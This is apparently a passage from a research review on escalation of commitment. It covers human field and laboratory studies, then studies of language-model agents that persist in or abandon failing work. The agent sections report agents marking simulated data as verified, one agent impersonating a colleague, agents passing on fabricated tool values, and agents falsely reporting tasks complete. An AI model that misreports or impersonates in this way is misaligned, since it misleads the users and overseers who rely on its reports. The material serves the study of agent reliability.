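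Private information matters most after training. A user who reads only an agent's final report misses details of the work that are in the transcript, much as an owner knows less than a manager. A training penalty can make an agent persist even without this gap, but the gap can keep the user from noticing that the agent has persisted too long.

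## Escalation in real projects, banks and companies

Most people in these experiments made decisions about imaginary companies, with little or nothing of their own at stake. Managers of real projects have more experience, better information and more to lose. Some still continue projects that run far over budget, but an outsider can rarely tell whether continuing was a mistake.

### Two public projects

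In 1978, British Columbia expected to lose $6 million by hosting a world's fair in Vancouver. By 1985, a year before the opening, the projected loss was over $300 million, but the provincial government had kept to its plan throughout. In *Expo 86* (1986), Ross and Staw call this a prototypical example of escalation.

The pressures on the government probably changed over those seven years. In 1978 it could have cancelled cheaply, but a $6 million loss gave it little reason to. By 1985 it had a strong reason to reconsider, but cancelling would have saved only the money not yet spent, and the province would have lost the ticket sales and visitors. The government would also have had to admit to voters that its plan had failed.

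In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) studied the Shoreham nuclear plant because nearly all earlier research concerned individuals, not organizations. The Long Island Lighting Company first expected the plant to cost $75 million. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, federal regulators required nuclear plants to have evacuation plans. In 1983, when Shoreham was nearly complete, the surrounding county decided that its residents could not be safely evacuated. The company finished the plant anyway. In 1989, after the cost had passed $5 billion, it agreed to close the plant, which had never operated commercially.

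Like the studio with the half-made film, the company may have been right to finish the plant despite the overrun. The plant was nearly complete in 1983, so finishing it made sense if the company was likely enough to get permission to run it.

A project can lose money through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose a project will be worth $200 million when complete and needs $150 million more. After the company spends $100 million, new problems appear, and the best forecast is that finishing will still take $150 million. If this happens twice, continuing looks worth $50 million at every review, but the company spends $350 million on a project worth $200 million. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a simulation, apparently based on Expo 86, that produces this kind of escalation without any decision error. In practice, though, a manager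 should start to distrust the forecasts after two have been wrong.

### How often software projects escalate

Famous failures are weak evidence about ordinary projects. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, estimated from a survey that 30% to 40% of information-system projects escalate to some degree. These projects had worse results and did worse on budget and schedule. But the survey measured perceptions, and people who know a project ended badly may be more likely to describe it as escalation.

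The researchers also tested which theory best separated the projects that escalated from those that did not. Measures based on self-justification, prospect theory and conflicts of interest between managers and owners all helped. The completion effect, the tendency to push on as the end comes nearer, worked best and classified over 70% of each group correctly. This agrees with the laboratory finding that nearness to completion affects escalation.

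The completion effect would still be a poor warning sign by itself. If 35% of projects escalate and the measure is right 70% of the time, it would correctly flag 24.5% of all projects and wrongly flag another 19.5%, so only 56% of the flagged projects would be escalating.

### Why persistence doesn't prove an error

An observer can see that a manager continued a project, but usually not what the manager knew. People also choose their own investments, so those who invest more probably wanted the result more to begin with, as with the mice and rats that accepted longer waits. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) points out that this problem remains even when shops set their prices at random, because only the keener customers buy at the high price.

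Camerer and Weber find this problem in three early field studies. Banks' readiness to write off bad loans was related to changes of manager. Supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisor had hired them, and entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more in them than those who had bought theirs. Escalation may explain these results, but so could beliefs that change slowly, even if nobody wished to defend a past decision. A supervisor who hires someone presumably thought well of that person from the start, and a founder may believe in a business more than a buyer does.

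### Playing time in professional basketball

Professional basketball offers unusually good data on escalation because each player's performance is public. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. An early pick is a large investment, since the team gives up the chance to take other players and usually pays a higher salary. In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) asked whether teams gave early picks more playing time than their performance deserved.

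They studied players from the first two rounds of the 1980–1986 drafts and compared their minutes per season, allowing for the previous year's performance, injuries, trades and the team's record. In their second year, players got about 23 more minutes for each place earlier they were drafted. The first choice would play 638 minutes more than an equally good player chosen 29th, or about 13 full games. By the fifth year the gap had shrunk to 386 minutes.

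Camerer and Weber expected this effect to disappear under closer examination. Early picks tend to go to bad teams, for example, and may play more because those teams have weaker substitutes. Draft order may also reflect ability that last year's statistics miss. They collected new data on 229 players from the 1986–1991 drafts, including the performance of each player's substitutes and an outside expert's pre-draft ranking.

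In their most demanding test, they first predicted each player's performance from draft order, past performance and other information. They then checked whether draft order still affected playing time after allowing for that prediction. If teams were using draft order only as a guide to ability, it should have had no remaining effect.

| Analysis | Extra minutes per draft place, year 2 | Year 5 |
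|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 23 | 14 |
| Camerer and Weber, original method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, two-step method | 14 | 2 |

With the two-step method, the effect was statistically significant only in the second and third years. The comparison is slightly uneven because this test included only players who stayed in the data for five years. Camerer and Weber conclude that earlier results had overstated the effect's size and duration by about a factor of two, but that an irrational effect remained.

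They couldn't identify its cause. The team that drafts a player is often the one that overrates him most, and it may take a season or two to accept that it was wrong. If it keeps playing him after the evidence favours someone else, that still counts as escalation. But its mistake is holding on to an optimistic forecast, and the sunk cost may not have influenced the decision.

Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, looked instead for a jump in playing time between the first and second rounds of the draft. From 1995, first-round players received guaranteed three-year contracts on a fixed scale, while second-round players usually got less money and often no guarantee. The last first-round player and the first second-round player should be about equally good, so a jump in playing time between them would suggest that the larger commitment mattered. Among 409 players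 drafted from 1995 to 2005, the researchers found no such advantage for first-round players. In the few comparisons with a significant difference, first-round players played less.

They also found no advantage for "lottery picks", the highly publicized early choices that go to teams that missed the playoffs. The last lottery pick costs only about 5% more than the next player drafted, so this comparison tests the effect of publicity more than the effect of money.

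These results weaken the case for escalation in the NBA but don't refute the earlier studies. If commitment declines gradually from the first pick to the last, there will be no jump at either boundary. The sample also left out players who never played 500 minutes in a season. Second-round players make a roster less often, so those in the sample may have been unusually good in ways that the statistics missed. That could hide a small advantage for first-round players.

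Salary is another measure of a team's commitment to a player, and teams can't easily forget it. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) reports that when two players performed equally well, the higher-paid one got slightly more court time. But a team may pay a player more because it knows about strengths that the statistics don't show, so here too the extra time may not be due to escalation.

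### Sunk costs in company takeovers

Guenzel found a setting in which the price of an investment changes after the decision to invest. When one company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay a million shares worth $100 each. If the stock market rises and the shares reach $108 before the deal closes, the buyer pays $108 million instead of $100 million for the same business. The price rose after both sides signed, so the extra $8 million can't reflect the buyer's greater optimism about the business when it agreed to the deal.

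A buyer's share price can also rise because of good news about the buyer itself, so Guenzel used only the part of the change that came from unexpected movements in the whole market. He measured the resulting cost relative to the buyer's size:

cost change = market-driven change in share price × fraction paid in shares × (price of deal / buyer's market value).

In a deal paid entirely in shares for a target worth 16% of the buyer, an 8% rise increases the cost by 1.28% of the buyer's value. That equals the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of cost changes in the data.

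The data cover takeovers by American public companies from 1980 to 2016. Guenzel identified 279 that used a fixed number of shares and that the buyer later sold off completely, and matched them with similar takeovers that the buyer kept. The median price was $99 million. A statistical model then estimated how the cost change affected the rate of sales in each later year. In the simplest version, an increase of 1.28 points multiplied the rate by

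e^(−0.065 × 1.28) = 0.92.

Buyers were therefore about 8% less likely to sell in a given year, and other versions of the model gave estimates of up to about 9%. If 10% of such businesses would normally be sold in a year, 9.2% would be sold instead. Sunk costs had a much smaller effect than the condition of the business. Financial trouble in the acquired company's industry raised the rate of sale by almost 50%.

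Guenzel found that market rises had no such effect when the contract fixed the price in dollars and adjusted the number of shares, and nor did market movements after fixed-share deals had closed. If buyers were keeping acquired businesses because a rising market had made them more valuable, the effect should have appeared in these cases too. Buyers and sellers called off only about 10% of share deals, and very rarely after the market rose, so the effect probably isn't due to buyers cancelling mediocre deals when the cost went up and keeping only the good ones.

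This is the strongest field evidence here that past costs affect professional decisions, because the cost varies while the investment's prospects stay largely the same. It comes close to the sunk-cost test proposed earlier for agents.

The effect was 30% to 50% smaller once the chief executive who had led the takeover had left. That fits self-justification, but also executives protecting their reputations. Guenzel found no sign that younger executives, who have longer careers to protect, drove the result. Executives also don't leave at random, and their successors may differ from them in other ways.

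The study can't show which individual decisions were wrong, because a difference between expensive and cheap takeovers could mean that companies keep the expensive ones too long or sell the cheap ones too soon. Guenzel also estimated when companies would have sold if the cost had not risen, and found that the companies underperformed between that date and the actual sale. This suggests that at least some waited too long, though he cautions that the data are not detailed enough to measure the loss precisely.

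Real money doesn't always produce this effect. In the reversal mentioned earlier, participants were less willing to continue after a larger investment, and Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) suggest in *Sunk cost in investment decisions* that an aversion to risk or to losses was the reason. Their result may differ from Guenzel's because their participants had to put in more money to continue, whereas a company can keep a disappointing business by doing nothing, and selling it makes the loss official.

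### Regret over abandoned projects

Guenzel studied executives dealing with the consequences of a single decision. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026), in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, tested whether a mistake on an earlier project affects a manager's next decision. Their subjects were real innovation managers, but the projects were fictional so that the researchers could control what the managers knew.

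In the first experiment, 126 managers read about a car airbag sensor that had already cost €15.68 million. Launching it would cost another €3 million, and it was expected to miss its targets for profit, sales and market share. Before deciding, each manager read one of two randomly assigned accounts of an earlier project. In one, the manager had backed a brake sensor that then failed. In the other, the manager had advised against the brake sensor and a competitor had succeeded with a similar product.

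Managers who had supposedly missed an opportunity were more willing to fund the airbag sensor than those who had supposedly had a failed launch, by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The margin of error is wide, so the difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to over two points. The experiment also had no group without a past mistake, so it can't show whether the missed opportunity made managers more persistent or the failed launch made them more cautious.

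The second experiment made the right answer clearer. Continuing with a new adhesive was worth $1.17 million, while another company was offering $1.8 million for the technology. Even so, 64% of the 176 managers recommended continuing, which would have left their company $630,000 worse off.

This time the managers had made the earlier mistake themselves, when choosing whether to launch a self-repairing concrete. Whatever they chose, the researchers told them it had been wrong. Those who had stopped the concrete project were again more willing to continue with the adhesive, by 0.7 points. People who tend to continue with everything would mostly have launched the concrete, so differences in personality probably made this gap smaller.

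Regret explains the result less well than the title implies. Managers who expected to regret dropping the adhesive were more likely to continue, but having missed an opportunity reliably increased that expected regret only among managers strongly focused on achievement and gains.

Both experiments nevertheless come close to testing how a revision penalty affects people. Managers received bad feedback either for changing course, when they heard that stopping a product was a mistake, or for persisting with it. That single piece of feedback about one product shifted their next decision about another.

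## How language-model agents respond to evidence of failure

Staw's students escalated in the funding exercise, but a language model did the opposite. Barkett and colleagues ran it on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The prompt added that senior managers were watching and that the model's job depended on sound judgment. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first choice. The table shows how much of the final $20 million went to the division that had received the original funding.

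| Who made the first choice | Given to that division after bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

In Staw's study, students who had chosen a division themselves gave it about $13.0 million after bad results and $9.2 million after good ones. In 500 runs where o4-mini's own choice had turned out badly, it never gave that division more than $8 million. It gave a failing division slightly less when it had chosen the division itself, whereas self-justification theory predicts that it would give more. But the case doesn't establish which division is the better investment, and the model may have put money where profits were rising. Following that rule prevents escalation here, but a model that followed it would also abandon any project that takes more than five years to pay off.

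### Pairs of models and loaded roles

Pairs of o4-mini copies escalated far more often when they decided as equals than when one decided and the other only advised. Every pair faced bad results and exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. Among equals, 249 of 251 pairs escalated (99.2%), compared with 115 of 249 pairs with an adviser (46.2%). Perhaps equals tend to settle on whatever the first message proposes, but the experiment didn't test this. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the column for each group's average allocation repeats the escalation rates. Its two figures average 0.73, while the paper gives an overall allocation of 0.49.

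Barkett and colleagues' study of the model as a lone adviser has a similar problem. The model never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest in a division that had declined. But when the division was recovering, it backed a plan to stay only 5.6% of the time and a plan to leave 85.8% of the time. This contradicts the first experiment, where recovering divisions got most of the money, so the researchers may have coded some of the advice backwards.

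In the final study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was now declining while another gained momentum. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and the executive also faced job insecurity, a divorce and a child's college fees. Across 2,000 runs, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

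Every run included these pressures, so the researchers compared the result with an even split. That is a poor baseline, because in the first experiment the model gave its failing division only 23%. Funding the declining division also served the executive's own interests, so a model that played the part faithfully would favour it. The 2,000 runs also provide less evidence than 2,000 varied answers would, because the published quartiles imply that at least half of the runs gave one of two answers, 64.61% or 83.60%.

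### What these prompts can show

The training data of language models probably includes descriptions of the experiments that researchers run on them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested the effect of this by naming the experiment in some prompts and presenting the same task as routine in others. When comparing the lengths of lines, gpt-oss-120B went along with a group's obviously wrong answer 83.3% of the time if the prompt named Asch's conformity experiment, and never if the prompt presented the task as routine. In some cases it stated the right answer before going along with the group.

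Naming the experiment had no such effect for sunk costs. In twelve combinations of wording, scenario and personality, mentioning a past investment changed the model's choices by at most 1.9 percentage points. The right choice was easy because the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which an agent at work usually has to conclude for itself.

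The same study shows why results from a loaded role are hard to interpret. In a test of whether people return favours, the model agreed to a burdensome request every time when one sentence described it as warm and cooperative, and refused almost every time when the sentence described it as skeptical, whether or not the other party had done it a favour. The executive's troubles in Barkett and colleagues' prompt could have masked the effect of past investment in the same way.

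A model can also make the same choice every time and still show a small effect in its probabilities. The model Jev always refused to invest, but it gave investing a higher probability when money had already been spent. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* repeated that test with an edited scenario, and the probability rose from 0% to about 9%, a larger increase than with the original wording. Memory of the famous version therefore probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

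Broader surveys of bias provide less evidence about escalation. In *CogBias*, judgment questions shifted the answers of three models by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, but these figures combine sunk costs with anchoring, base-rate neglect and status quo bias. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separated questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, from questions about beliefs, such as how to interpret evidence. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 matched it on one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

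If that pattern applied to escalation, better models would recognize sooner that a project was failing, but they would also be more willing, as people are, to take risks to recover a loss. This is a guess about current models, because Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024.

In a game designed to study persistence, models varied widely in how persistent they were. Players collected three kinds of sea animal to fill as many fishing nets as possible, and could switch between them as the offers changed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* found that Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people did, while other models ranged from one extreme to the other. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, switched unusually often, perhaps partly because it often failed to name an available option.

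### Dead ends and wrong hunches

Xiao and Yu tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on searches through small collections of invented documents. Most models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after ten steps down a dead end than after ten unrelated steps. The drop was 15 percentage points for Opus 5, 8 for Sonnet 5 and 5 or less for the two versions of GPT-5.6. These models always switched after unrelated steps, so Opus 5 still switched about 85% of the time after a dead end. Qwen3-Next, the most affected model, was already much less likely to switch after two steps down a dead end.

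The researchers had written those ten steps themselves. In a further test, they rigged the early search results so that the agent's own searches led it into the dead end. Many runs ended before the agent reached an unrigged search result, but most agents that reached one switched. The prepared histories may therefore exaggerate how reluctant agents are to leave dead ends they reached themselves, although the agents in the runs that ended early could have been the least likely to switch.

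Xiao and Yu also tested how agents handle evidence against a user's hunch. The user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points for both versions of GPT-5.6, compared with runs in which the user suggested no answer. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss.

The models that did worse had trouble either finding contrary evidence or using it. The GPT-5.6 models were much less likely to find documents that contradicted the user, possibly because their queries repeated the suggested name. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always found such documents, but still gave the user's answer about 45% of the time after opening one. Deference to the user could explain both problems, so they don't necessarily show that the agents were committed to beliefs of their own.

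### Contrary evidence in failed runs

Agents also overlook evidence when nobody has planted a false lead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) opens with a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

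The main study covered 95 other failed runs from multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible.

| What agents did with the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on it | 7 |
| Acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |
| Received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
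| Never received it | 1 |

In one of the 19 runs, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The sample includes only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often agents act on contrary evidence overall. Suppose 610 runs had contained such evidence, and agents had acted on it in 549 and succeeded in all but seven of those. If the other 61 runs all failed, agents would have acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 failed runs, the same as in this sample, despite having acted on it in 90% of all 610 runs.

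In 34 runs, agents responded after noticing a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the original error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the agents returned to the same loop in another form. Counting plan revisions would therefore overstate how flexible these agents were.

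Another model, Claude, did all the labelling, and no person checked a sample. Among runs with an earlier human label, Claude placed the first error within one step of that label 59% of the time, though the two labels were defined slightly differently. Some failures had an outside cause. In about 16 runs, a content filter crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

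*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes one research agent that misdiagnosed its errors and another that disregarded a conflict it had noticed. The first agent, which was running a simulation of atoms, mistook a folder for a file, blamed the resulting problems on the heating rate, and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors. It might have changed course if the error message had clearly identified the path as a folder. The second agent, which was identifying a molecule, noticed that its proposed structure would produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, but submitted the structure anyway. Better information alone would not have helped this agent, because it had already recognized the conflict.

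### Settling on an approach early

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked inside the model for a sign of when an agent has settled on an approach. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers computed from everything in the transcript so far. When the ten hidden states for a question were more similar at the fourth step, the ten runs also tended to be closer in length (a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variation in length).

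Much of this association arose because runs that had read similar documents had similar hidden states and later behaved similarly. Controlling for the text of the documents nearly eliminated the association. It was also absent for the harder half of the questions.

Settling early was not a sign of being wrong. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the model usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mehta and Datta also told the model, at the third step, to commit to one strategy. Its runs varied 28% less in length than when they added neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was almost the same (90.8% and 90.2%), but most of the questions were ones the model either always or never got right.

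### Repeating a failed call

Language models tend to copy text already in their context, so an agent can repeat a failed action because its transcript contains that action. This cause of repeated mistakes involves neither past investment nor belief. *Feedback That Backfires* measured the effect in six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four possible tool calls, their average probability of choosing a particular faulty one rose from 6% before the transcript showed that call failing to 54% afterwards.

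To find the cause, the study compared the real error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. This splits the change in the call's log-probability into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's text + effect of marking it as failed.

The text accounted for 83% of the increase. Marking the call as failed made little difference, and in one of the two test settings it slightly raised the chance of repetition. The record of the failure mainly gave the models something to copy.

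The study created the faulty calls by altering correct ones, so the models would not have made most of them themselves. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) found that a record of an illegal move made small models more likely to play it, but mainly when they would not have chosen it anyway. Moves they had been about to play became less likely, although the models still repeated 38% of them. A record of failure therefore seems to help with an agent's own mistakes, but not enough to reliably prevent repeats. The copying effect also weakened as the models got larger, so it may be much smaller in today's leading models. Where it does occur, it could make an agent look committed to a failing method even if rewards had not taught it to persist.

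### Blocked tools

Agents make both errors, stopping too soon and persisting too long, in *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 327 retail tasks. The agent must find suitable tools among 1,665 and use at least five in the right order within 100 turns. In some runs, the software replaces tools the agent needs with ones that return an error message, return a false value (such as a refund status of "tuna") or do a related but different job. At least one way to reach the answer always remains.

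GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of the tasks with no tools blocked, about 30% with only one route left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. False values were the most harmful fault. Across the four models examined closely, agents used a false value in a later call 42% of the time but never used an error message that way. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* similarly found that the type of fault affected agents' behaviour more than the choice of model, and that the four agents it tested recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs.

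In about 70% of the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, the agent made some progress, took an unhelpful step and never made progress again. Agents seldom failed because they lacked an alternative. In failed runs without blocking, they had already found a tool that would have moved them forward before 78% of their unhelpful calls. They tended to use tools they had found recently instead of going back to earlier ones.

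The models differed most in what they did once they were lost.

| Model | Tasks completed, no blocking | Average turns | Most common ending of failed runs | Share of failures: no blocking → blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 22.9 | Says it can't find the answer | 77.3% → 80.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52.2% | 57.9 | Keeps searching without an answer | 90.8% → 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31.4 | Gives a wrong value | 58.8% → 65.9% |
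| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 19.1 | Gives a wrong value | 81.7% → 71.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash completed almost the same share of tasks but failed in opposite ways. GPT-5.4 gave up even though it had been told every task had a solution. Gemini-3.5-Flash made about ten searches for every tool it used, like the agents that keep searching after judging the results useless. It was right to keep pursuing the goal, since the tasks were solvable, but it kept using a method that had stopped working.

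When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five points, so giving up was probably more a result of being lost than the cause of failure.

None of these results shows that a revision penalty in training causes persistence. The researchers varied prompts, histories and tools, but in none of this work, from the funding exercise to the blocked tools, did they compare copies of a model trained with and without such a penalty. In the chest game, a revision penalty could make an agent either persist or give up, but so could many other differences between the models.

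### Stopping too soon

Other benchmarks count how often agents abandon work they could have continued. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave coding agents 104 tasks, each to build a whole software project from a written description. It classed a run as stopping early if the agent declared the work finished within 100 turns. Qwen3-Thinking did this in 49.0% of tasks, GPT-5 in 13.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. In another 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 never declared the work finished, often because it paused to ask whether it should proceed. That might be reasonable with a user present, but here the work stopped because nobody answered.

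Newer models still stop before finishing a task. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research project. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had written a hypothesis and a way to test it, but no code. It then said it was stopping and was ready for its next instruction.

An agent that stops early may not know how to go on. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that pursue a patient's case through many steps, found that most runs ended before the action limit with the work only partly done, and that agents often reported the case as complete. When the researchers supplied a route they had verified, Gemini Flash's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark's from 44.0% to 97.2%. Missing knowledge therefore explains most of these failures better than unwillingness to continue.

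A benchmark made up only of solvable tasks rewards persistence, because stopping is always wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs each task the agent should carry out with a similar one where it should hold back. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5% on the paired measure, and the average was 45.7%. All 17 models succeeded on 36% of the tasks that called for action but on only 9% of those that called for restraint. In this benchmark, models more often acted when they should have held back than held back when they should have acted. Rates from different benchmarks can't be combined into a single conclusion, since each rate depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks reward persistence.

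Coding agents also keep working after they have succeeded. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked when an agent first produced a correct fix for a software problem. In successful runs, typically 35% to 60% of the steps came after that point. The agents couldn't see the tests that would decide their score, so some of this extra work was sensible checking. In some runs, however, the extra work broke a correct fix.

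## Measures that reduced escalation in people

Escalation in people has several causes, and researchers have tried to reduce it by giving decision-makers better information, changing how others evaluate them, and handing the decision to a rule or another person. The measures that leave people the least room to defend their original choice have tended to work best, but few of the results are well established.

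### Six techniques in one experiment

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared six techniques by measuring how much money people put into a losing course of action after bad news. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) summarizes the techniques and the results.

| Technique | Instruction to participants | Money allocated after bad news |
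|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Set minimum results in advance, and change policy if the project misses them | Less |
| Less threatening failure | Worry less about justifying the first decision | Less |
| Process accountability | Evaluators will judge how well you make decisions | Less |
| Outcome accountability | Evaluators will judge how well your first investment turned out | More |
| Thorough analysis | List each option's advantages and disadvantages before deciding | No clear reduction |
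| Decisions as a sign of ability | Your decisions are a reliable indicator of your ability | No clear reduction |

Thorough analysis may have failed because people who favour a project can always find advantages to list. Simonson and Staw suggested that people need someone to point out the important parts of a decision, not just give general instructions. A minimum target does this by specifying in advance which results should prompt a change.

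### Judging the process instead of the outcome

People expect to be evaluated under both process and outcome accountability, but the two create different incentives. The manager described earlier, whose job depended on the first division's recovery, had a reason not to switch divisions even if the other was better. An evaluator who judges the process would instead ask whether the manager responded sensibly to the evidence, so the manager could switch safely and might be judged badly for refusing to.

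Process accountability is therefore the closest human equivalent of removing a revision penalty. It reduces c, the loss a person suffers only if they change course, without changing what each option is worth to the company. It works only if evaluators can recognize a good process. If they prefer consistency for its own sake, as Dorison and colleagues' observers did, a promise to judge the process may leave much of the penalty in place.

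Simonson and Staw's "outcome accountability" differs from an outcome reward for an AI agent. Under outcome accountability, people were judged by how their first investment turned out, so switching could not improve their evaluation. An outcome reward doesn't depend on how the agent's first method turned out.

Psychologists who repeated the original process accountability experiment, copying its materials and procedure as closely as they could, found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second test with a stronger accountability instruction and a larger sample also found no effect. The original result may have been a fluke. But telling participants about an evaluation is a weak substitute for changing how an employer promotes and dismisses people, so the failed replications are weaker evidence about the effect of removing a real penalty. Process accountability may also work by making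 people search for information more even-handedly, which may take longer to affect decisions than a short experiment allows.

Research on other kinds of judgment is more favourable to process accountability. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found better judgments under process accountability in experiments that required combining several clues, although the researchers dispute that it is always the better choice.

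### Making failure less threatening

*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) found that telling people a failed decision had been reasonable at the time backfired. The participants were 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. Staw and Ross had advised companies to give managers this reassurance, which should help if people persist because they are afraid of looking incompetent.

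The employees imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget on winning a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give them a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. That chance was worth only $20,000, so they should have stopped. Half read that they had authorized the budget, and the other half read that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied whether the feedback praised or criticized the judgment of whoever had authorized it.

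| Who authorized the budget | Continued after criticism | Continued after praise |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 9 of 29 (31%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| A predecessor | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

Among people responsible for the budget, praise more than doubled the share who continued. The margin of error is wide, but the true difference is probably at least 13 percentage points. Among people who had taken over from a predecessor, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

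The researchers also asked people for the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the remaining money. The correct answer is 40%, since a 40% chance of $100,000 is worth $40,000. Responsible people answered 29% on average after praise and 49% after criticism. Criticism therefore prevented escalation partly by making people so cautious that they would have turned down a worthwhile investment with a 45% chance of success. Those who had taken over averaged 40% to 41%, almost exactly right, although individual answers varied widely. These averages apparently exclude 18 people who gave no percentage, 14 of whom would have continued whatever the odds.

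Dunegan and colleagues' result doesn't necessarily contradict Simonson and Staw's. Praising someone's judgment may imply that the project is still promising, which reassurance about their career need not do. Dunegan and colleagues' experiment also can't separate the effect of praise from that of wording, because stopping was described as a way to "save" $40,000 after praise but as accepting a $60,000 loss after criticism. A company that wants to make stopping less threatening could tell the manager that stopping won't count against them, without defending the original plan.

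### Stopping rules

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives facing a failing product launch. Two aids improved the executives' information. One highlighted uncertainty and possible bad outcomes, and the other highlighted what else the company could do with the money. Two more aids were stopping rules, which fixed at launch the conditions for withdrawing the product. The executives wrote one of these rules themselves and received the other ready-made. The fifth aid brought in a new person to decide whether to stop.

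The new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by the ready-made rule. Neither better information nor rules that the executives wrote themselves helped much. According to Pala and colleagues, the researchers explained that managers distort information to justify their commitment. Managers who believed they could control the uncertainties also continued to escalate.

None of the five aids removed the bias completely. Some executives continued with a launch that had failed the ready-made rule, so they apparently overrode it. A manager with authority over a project can usually make an exception to a rule, but software can prevent an AI agent from doing so by enforcing a limit.

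The failure of self-written rules is surprising because Simonson and Staw's participants also set their own minimum targets, and those targets helped. The results may conflict because the two experiments measured different things. Setting a target could lead someone to invest less without leading them to stop. An executive who is optimistic at launch may also write a lenient rule, or later decide that special circumstances explain the poor results.

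In a laboratory study of spending on a software product, participants escalated less when they had a standard for judging the feedback. In three experiments on competitions, with 1,229 participants in all, setting oneself a limit did not prevent escalation. Direct experience of the same trap prevented it, as did learning what had happened to other people.

### Budgets

A budget is a stopping rule based on how much a person has spent. Heath (1995) argued that people set mental budgets and become reluctant to continue once they have used them up. Budgets can therefore counteract escalation if people set them and track their spending.

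But a budget limit is based on past spending, which is a sunk cost, and doesn't account for the value of the remaining work. When the studio with the half-made film had spent its original budget of $150 million, it needed another $135 million to finish a film that would gross $200 million. Enforcing the budget at that point would have left the studio $65 million worse off. It could have avoided this loss by using the limit to trigger a review comparing the remaining cost with the expected income. A review gives managers another chance to defend the project, though, so it protects less against escalation than a strict limit does.

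### Better information

Information sometimes reduces escalation more than it did in the experiment with the executives. Pala and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people invested less when researchers gave them alternatives, made costs visible or repeated news of failure. The meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues also supports telling people about alternatives. In many of these experiments, however, the researchers supplied just one useful fact. Managers of real projects must find such a fact among many others, some of which support continuing.

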